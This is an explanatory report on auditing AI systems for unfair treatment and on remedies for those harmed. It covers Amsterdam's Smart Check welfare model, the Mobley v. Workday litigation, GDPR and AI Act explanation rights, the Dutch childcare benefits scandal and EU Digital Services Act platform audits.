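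A woman rejected by Model A could point to Model B. The employer might reply that B yields 79 qualified interviewees to A's 80, but a difference of one in 100 interviews is well within chance. She could also point to Model C, which does better than A on both business performance and unequal effects. Comparing the models on those two measures alone wouldn't reveal that C is much worse for privacy.

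Courts would also lack data on how rejected applicants would have performed. Somebody who already has the records can build a rule that fits them perfectly. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects exactly the people who succeeded in the old data and everyone in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap on the second, but no employer could use it. They therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, given its complexity relative to the original. Model B would do well on that test, since it is the original model with one input removed.

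A vendor might also object that the search could go on forever, since there may always be a slightly better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different model families instead of only adjusting one. An auditor can then ask the vendor which alternatives it tried, on what data, and why it stopped.

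US lenders now have less reason to do this. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the rule removed the test under which a lender had to justify an unequal effect and could still lose if a less discriminatory alternative was available. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts won't necessarily agree with the bureau. In its complaint in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court to reject the rule as contrary to fifty years of consistent authority. According to KPMG (2026), the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain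 unchanged. The rule also doesn't apply to hiring, so the résumé vendor's customers still face the old test.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make most of these choices for Smart Check, a model it developed from 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of their investigations they found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

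*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by the Pulitzer Center, describes the project, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated together. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as applicants' assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and gave the journalists several versions. Applicants can't easily change whether they received benefits before, so sharing the model may help fraudsters less than many agencies would have expected.

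Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model for bias. The city ran the tests on its own data and returned only totals, because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as follows:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
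| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflicted because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. Those rates came from labels that city staff had assigned, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

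The city decided to equalise the third measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the second measure focused too narrowly on efficiency. To reduce the gap, the city trained the model with less weight on non-Western applicants' past cases that had warranted investigation and more weight on those that had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

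This removed most of the gap on the city's chosen measure, but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made the model worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Lighthouse goes too far in calling such side effects mathematically guaranteed. The theorems show that the gaps can't all be zero, but they don't show that narrowing one always widens another, and a more accurate model might have narrowed several.

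The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch people. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that its model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

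Amsterdam ran about 1,600 live applications through the adjusted model in 2023. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality had reversed, so that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The share of cases that warranted investigation was lower among live applications than in the training data, which probably explains the excess flags but not the reversal.

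The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications. With only 1,600 cases, chance may also explain some of the differences between groups. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the adjusted model was biased in any particular direction, but it also failed to show that the model was fair.

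Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. He told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot showing that "the algorithm contained enormous bias". The city said the project had to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty and could not. The team had wanted about another year of testing. When the project stopped, the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

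No screening process could meet a condition of certainty, including the one Amsterdam went back to. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the city knew that its caseworkers were biased too. His objection is fair, but it assumes that the model and the caseworkers were the only options. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had opposed the project since March 2022 on grounds that a fairer model would not have addressed. It considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

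### Should auditors make the value choices?

Amsterdam could not have determined by calculation which measure to equalise. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation on how to resolve such conflicts, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. There is a good case that someone other than the auditor should make that choice.

Auditors are not elected, and the people who bear the consequences can't remove them. The organization being audited often pays them, so an auditor who is free to choose the measure of fairness has a reason to choose one that the client passes. *Auditing AI* describes the view that nobody can develop a benchmark for how ethical a system is, and that audits should focus on values and the trade-offs between them. It also describes Z-Inspection, an audit method that starts by identifying the people a system affects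 and what they value. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She called those questions "something you cannot put into a checkbox". The council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

On the other hand, an auditor can't avoid value choices altogether. Lighthouse found the bias against parents because it decided to test for it. If an audit reports four measures and no conclusion, the auditee is free to advertise the most flattering one, as Northpointe could by citing its tool's precision. And if the law sets no standard, as is the case for New York City's impact ratios, an auditor who declines to judge may leave the decision to the company that profits from it.

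The auditor can make some judgements without taking over the decision. If one model is better than another for everyone concerned, the auditor can reject the worse one without deciding whose interests matter more. The auditor can also report that the auditee chose its measure after seeing the results, or never consulted the people affected. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council's advice led the city to drop variables such as age, but the council had no power to stop the pilot. An auditor could have reported this and left the elected councillors to decide whether to go ahead.

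## What redress follows when an AI system treats people unfairly?

Suppose the résumé vendor accepts the auditor's finding, removes career breaks from its model and passes the next test. This corrective action protects future applicants, but it does nothing for the women who missed interviews last year. Redress is for the people the old version harmed, and can mean notice of what happened, an explanation, corrected data, a new decision or money.

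### Correcting the system

The right correction depends on the cause. New training data may help if the model learned from hiring decisions that favoured men. A different threshold may help if the gap appears mainly among the highest scores. The employer could have recruiters read the résumés just below the cut-off, but the recruiters need to know why the software marked an applicant down and have the authority to overrule it. Suspending the software stops the immediate harm, though whatever replaces it may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. If no version is acceptable, the vendor has to withdraw the product.

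The vendor then needs to test the corrected version on applications it didn't use to develop the correction. Otherwise it may have fixed the problem only for last year's applicants. The test should include groups that had no problem before, because Amsterdam's correction for nationality made its model worse for full-time parents.

From December 2027, Article 20 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system that breaches the act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to inform the organisations using it. The article doesn't require anyone to reopen decisions the faulty version has already influenced.

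### Which applicants were wronged?

In the résumé example, ten more women would have had interviews if the software had selected men and women at equal rates. But it rejected 460 women, and the impact ratio can't show which ten of them would have been interviewed.

Running the old applications through the corrected model doesn't show for certain who was treated unfairly either. The new model selects 46 women. Suppose 36 of them got interviews the first time and ten did not. Another equally accurate corrected model might pick a different ten, so the vendor could more safely treat these ten as people to reconsider first than as the definite victims.

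An auditor with the stored model can test one applicant at a time, but the result can mislead because the same change may also raise other applicants' scores and the cut-off. Suppose a woman scored 71 when the cut-off was 74, and scores 75 once the auditor deletes the career break from her résumé. If the auditor deletes career breaks from everyone's résumés, other applicants' scores rise too, the cut-off moves to 76, and she still misses out.

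One answer is to compensate everyone for a lost chance. If one interview in five leads to a job, the ten missing interviews would have led to two more jobs for the women. If each job was worth $46,000 more than what the applicant did instead, the total loss is $92,000, or $200 for each of the 460. Hardly anyone would sue for $200, so claims like this are practical only if many people can bring them together.

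A good result for the group doesn't show that the software treated each person fairly. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an aggregate bias audit and still systematically screen people out.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to ask for human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision, but the human reviewer may still uphold it.

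The word "alone" could have left a large gap, because companies often buy a score from another firm and make the decision themselves. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employer whose recruiters never open the 900 lowest-scoring applications would struggle to argue that a person rejected them.

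The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In a ruling on 27 February 2025, the court explained what this means. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was actually good.

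Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it applied so that the woman whose credit it assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full description of every step isn't enough either, because the explanation must let an ordinary person check that the data are accurate and lawfully used.

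A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. The person is therefore in a stronger position than most outside auditors, because the company doesn't make the final decision about what to withhold. But the customer had to go back to court to enforce a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract.

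Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The amendment is part of a separate proposal from the one that delayed the AI Act. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position and would begin negotiations, so the existing article still applies.

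The AI Act adds two rights. One, under Article 85, lets anyone who thinks somebody has broken the act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article gives the complainant no right to a new decision or compensation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring systems. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a person made the final decision. It doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

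Article 86 of the act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant would probably struggle to rely on Article 86 before then.

### Algorithmic recourse

A rejected applicant may care more about how to get a different answer than about how the model works. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic recourse" for telling a person what change would reverse the decision.

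Suppose a lender gives 10 points for each €1,000 of monthly income and 4 points for each year in the applicant's current job, and subtracts 5 points for each open loan. It lends to anyone with at least 30 points. Ana earns €2,500 a month, has been in her job for two years and has two open loans. She scores 25 + 8 − 10 = 23, so she needs 7 more points.

| What Ana does | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
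| Gets a raise of €700 a month | 32 + 8 − 10 = 30 | Approved |
| Stays in her job two more years | 25 + 16 − 10 = 31 | Approved |
| Pays off one loan | 25 + 8 − 5 = 28 | Refused |
| Pays off both loans | 25 + 8 − 0 = 33 | Approved |
| Moves to a job that pays €700 more | 32 + 0 − 10 = 22 | Refused |

A program that looked for the smallest change in one number might tell Ana to earn €700 more. If her employer won't give her a raise, she will probably look for another job, and changing jobs will lower her score below where it started. The program treated income and time in a job as independent, but a change in one often changes the other.

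Advice can also go out of date. Ana might spend a year paying off both loans and reach 25 + 12 = 37 points, but by then the lender might have raised its threshold to 40. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then carry the risk if more borrowers began to default.

Lenders reasonably worry that some people will improve their score without becoming safer borrowers. Ana could pay off both loans with money borrowed from her brother, and the formula would approve her although she owes as much as before.

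Recourse is the wrong remedy when the original decision was unfair. If the two loans belong to another woman with the same name, Ana needs the lender to correct its records and decide again. If the formula deducted points for time spent caring for a child, advising her to work for two more years would leave her to make up for the lender's mistake. An auditor can check for this by comparing how much different groups would have to do to follow the advice. The auditor can also resubmit a sample of refused applications with the recommended changes to see whether the lender would approve them.

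### Compensation in Europe

Someone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation for financial loss or for harm such as distress. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the claimant must show some damage beyond the breach itself, but that the damage needn't be serious.

EU discrimination law is often a better fit for the résumé case. If a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. An audit with an impact ratio of 0.67 could be one of those facts, but getting the audit is harder. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court could hold the employer's refusal to disclose any information against the employer.

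The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. An audit might help to show that the requirement wasn't met.

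The directive would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but it is of little use to a rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

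### The federal retreat in the United States

An applicant who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the main US federal law on job discrimination, can obtain back pay or a court order. Congress allows punitive damages and damages for distress only in cases of intentional discrimination.

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, told agencies to give them low priority. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the case of Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who had complained that the company's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women.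 The EEOC closed her complaint, and she sued the agency. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the suit because she had no standing to challenge the EEOC's decision, and suggested that she sue Amazon herself.

The statute hasn't changed, so Cross and others can still do that. Even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The greater loss for applicants is probably the EEOC's investigations. The agency can demand an employer's records at no cost to the person who complained, while an applicant who sues has to find a lawyer and fight for the same records.

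Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools. Its legislators dropped a requirement to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, so rejected applicants will know that software was involved but not why they were rejected.

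### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023, instead of the employers that had turned him down. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him, some within hours.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. In 2024 she accepted that a vendor could be liable as an agent of employers if those employers had handed part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at that stage as a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

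Workday wanted to limit the collective to people who were qualified and had a reasonable chance of a job. As HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* explains, the court refused because the harm in a disparate-impact case is losing a fair chance to compete, rather than losing the job. Applicants can therefore bring the claim without showing that they would have been hired, which partly avoids the difficulty of finding the ten women among the 460, but they still need to show that the software assessed them.

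On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also kept the claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. According to Sellers, these signs include employment gaps, so the claim resembles the career-break problem in the résumé example. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

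The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to certify the case as a class action. According to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they allege that Workday trained its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so may have reproduced old biases, but Workday disputes this.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. The company argues that the case concerns three different features, built by two companies, which each employer switches on and configures for itself, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't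 include it.

These are serious objections, but the evidence is missing partly because of who holds the records. In May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

Workday's further argument about causation is that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. It would badly damage the case if the features made no difference to selection rates, but a list of rejections from both kinds of employer can't be used to tell whether the software made rejection more likely for older applicants, because rejection is the usual result of any job application. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers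 received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, so about 92 per cent of applications led to no offer.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has tried to compensate tens of thousands of people after a childcare benefit scandal in which an algorithm was one of several causes. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without being told what had raised the scores. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority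 €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The fine was paid to the state rather than to the parents.

The checks were so damaging because officials applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused payment plans to those it accused of intent or gross negligence. Some parents lost their homes. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

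A fairer model would not have prevented all of this, because separate anti-fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of their customers, about 300 families in the best-known case. Parents could be ruined without a high risk score, and low-income families had the most to lose because they received the largest benefits. Under the EU's 2019 guidelines, as PANELFIT summarises them, organisations should give particular attention to vulnerable people when providing redress, but many of these parents spent years disputing debts with the authority that had wrongly accused them.

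In the best-known case, benefits stopped in 2014. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation in 2017, and the first payments came at the end of 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and days later the government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Later measures cancelled debts and gave victims' children between €2,000 and €10,000 each, depending on age.

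A flat payment avoids having to work out each person's loss, but it overpays a parent who lost €3,000 and greatly undercompensates one who lost a house. Parents with larger losses could apply for more, but their claims had to be assessed individually, which was slow. Roughly 70,000 people applied. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, and many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses, more than a decade after the first benefits stopped.

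### Do audits help claimants?

A published audit can give an applicant the statistics she needs to start a case. But a company that expects its findings to appear in court has a reason to audit less thoroughly or, as some New York employers seem to have done, to keep the results secret.

The Workday case shows how a company can lawfully keep its bias tests secret. The plaintiffs asked for the test results, and on 29 May 2026 Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, the tests were for legal advice, not business use, and it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also published a fact sheet that referred to its bias testing, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court didn't waive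 the privilege.

A company can therefore tell customers that it tests rigorously and still keep the results from people who allege that its product harmed them. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to get the same protection. The argument for this arrangement is that lawyers will hear about problems nobody would put in a public report, and that companies will fix some of them. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The arrangement could also make audits worse, since engineers who need the results to correct a model may not be allowed to see them.

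From October 2027, Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, although using an automated tool is no defence. This gives employers a reason to disclose good results, but they can withhold bad ones by keeping them with their lawyers, unless the courts give credit only to employers that disclose all their tests and show what they did about the failures.

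Mandatory audits are harder to hide because an audit that a company must publish or send to a regulator is unlikely to meet the conditions that protected Workday's tests. The same ruling gives some support for this. Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for the federal government, because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers and the reports could show whether it knew of disparities. A company might respond by commissioning a narrow audit for the regulator and a more thorough one for its lawyers. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and the evidence on candour consists mostly of auditors' accounts and lawyers' advice.

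## What have the EU's mandatory platform audits shown?

The largest online platforms have been through two rounds of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the first reports from a third round came out in late 2026. Auditors have found many faults in how platforms handle complaints and reports of illegal content, but have learned much less about the AI systems that select what people see.

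### How a platform audit runs

The platform must first assess how its service could spread illegal content, harm children or damage public debate. It must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. It must then take steps to reduce them. The auditor it hires examines this work and the platform's compliance with its other duties.

In the first round, auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the five ways of gathering evidence that it takes from financial auditing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform confirms receipt when somebody reports an illegal post:

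- Inspection: the auditor reads the policy, the code or a sample of past reports.
- Observation: the auditor watches the platform's staff process a report.
- Inquiry: the auditor asks the manager responsible.
- Confirmation: the auditor asks an outsider, such as a charity that often reports posts, whether the confirmations arrived.
- Re-performance: the auditor submits a report and waits for the reply.

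The auditor also needs a criterion, and the act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" that need defining. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that when the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY therefore used the text of the act and, where available, Meta's own definitions. Meta took "timely" handling of a complaint to mean within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content to mean at least seven infringements in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. EY was thus partly checking whether Meta had followed its own reading of the law, although regulators and users can now dispute the definitions because they have been published.

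The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation, or a disclaimer of opinion if it can't reach one. A single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. The platform replies in an implementation report. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for example, has separate entries on translating its terms and conditions, on risk assessment, and on "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms.

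### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
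| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The averages hide large changes in both directions. When somebody reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15 to 43 per cent, the worst result for any obligation. On the duty to prioritise trusted flaggers' reports, the share rose from zero to 23 per cent. Platforms did much better at telling users why their posts had been restricted, where the share fell from 26 to 5 per cent.

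In the second round, auditors reached no negative conclusions on the duties covering recommender systems, which select posts or videos for each user. In the first round, 13 to 25 per cent of conclusions were negative, depending on the duty. Auditors still commented that many platforms gave too little detail about how their systems weigh different factors.

Results were weaker on the scheme's central duty, which requires services to take adequate measures against their risks. Only 30 per cent of services got a fully positive conclusion on this duty, while 43 per cent got comments and 9 per cent got a negative conclusion. Auditors reached no conclusion for 17 per cent.

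Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round of audits, but had the highest share of them in the second. KPMG's counting method may exaggerate the change, because Wikipedia's second-round auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the act, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every obligation in the article. Stripchat, an adult site undergoing its first audit, got a fully positive report, which KPMG counted in the same way. The shopping platform Temu and the adult site XNXX also owed a first report but had not published one by December 2025.

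### The third round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third-round reports available on 1 December 2026. Some were still missing then, so it is too early for a count comparable to KPMG's.

Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. This gives auditors a more precise standard, which the platforms didn't write. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can evidently take a position on what the law requires, but the two negative ratings had not changed Pornhub's policy.

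The platforms' risk assessments also cover generative AI more than they did a year earlier. Google added the risks that people will use AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, allegedly made of people without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as images that people make elsewhere and post on X. An auditor who checked only that the assessment had a section on the subject would miss how X treated it.

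Third-round audits also cover the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The audits will later cover more AI, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms at the same time.

### Different tests for the same duty

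Solarova and her colleagues compared the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to see what the auditors had done to reach their conclusions. They looked at three duties that depend on how an algorithm behaves. EY audited the first three services and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
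| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported that the system sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, so didn't examine how TikTok determines age |
| Don't target adverts using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Checked that the system blocked banned keywords |

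Some of these tests could hardly have detected a violation. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult in the Facebook audit. A keyword filter stops an advertiser from targeting "diabetes", but the advertiser can still reach much the same people through their interest in sugar-free recipes and glucose monitors.

The choice of test also seems to have affected the results. Solarova and colleagues observed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted lacking evidence, while YouTube got positive ones on claims without supporting statistics. A platform can get a worse result because its auditor was more candid. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the services differ.

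The researchers had only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. But Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, came to a similar view. His example is the act's requirement that users can choose recommendations that aren't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting on after users chose it. EY didn't mention the problem, which an auditor could have found by selecting the option and coming back later.

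In reports that Holznagel examined, EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended, and may reproduce the biases of their programmers. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. The Commission's rules for these audits require tests where an auditor has "reasonable doubts", and he thinks years of research and leaks about recommender systems should have raised such doubts.

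### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also use automated accounts that behave like people, a descendant of the paired testers that social scientists use to detect discrimination. To find out whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, an auditor would:

1. Create one set of accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and another for users aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, sexes and EU countries.
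2. Give each account a history by searching for and watching videos about its interest, such as gaming or fitness.
3. Have every account use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days.
4. Count the adverts that match each account's interest.

If the younger accounts don't see significantly fewer matching adverts than the older ones, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

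This would test what the platform does over several weeks, and auditors could repeat it on other platforms. They also would not have to rely on a platform's description of itself, which can be wrong. In one study the researchers cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

But the proposed comparison could produce both false passes and false failures. If 30 per cent of the adverts shown to adults matched their interests, compared with 20 per cent for minors, the platform would pass even if it was still profiling minors, only less than adults. A platform that had stopped profiling minors could fail if the auditor used too few accounts for the difference to be statistically significant. A better test would compare minors with one another. If young gaming fans see more gaming adverts than young fitness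 fans do, the platform is using their interests in some way, though the auditor would still have to rule out adverts chosen to suit the video on the screen.

The researchers also acknowledge that each platform needs its own software, that simulated users don't behave much like real ones, and that other teams often can't reproduce the results of existing studies. Simulated users also can't show whether a company has an independent compliance officer or keeps its records. The researchers therefore want the method to supplement ordinary audits.

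### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting's audit of X was the most critical of the first round. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Albert compared all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that only FTI gave negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission had been investigating X over the same duties since December 2023.

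FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X told the auditors that it had a separate assessment of the risks from data, but didn't produce it. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard and not considering whether leaving the posts up created a risk. FTI gave no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to keep the documents behind its risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that X had kept them.

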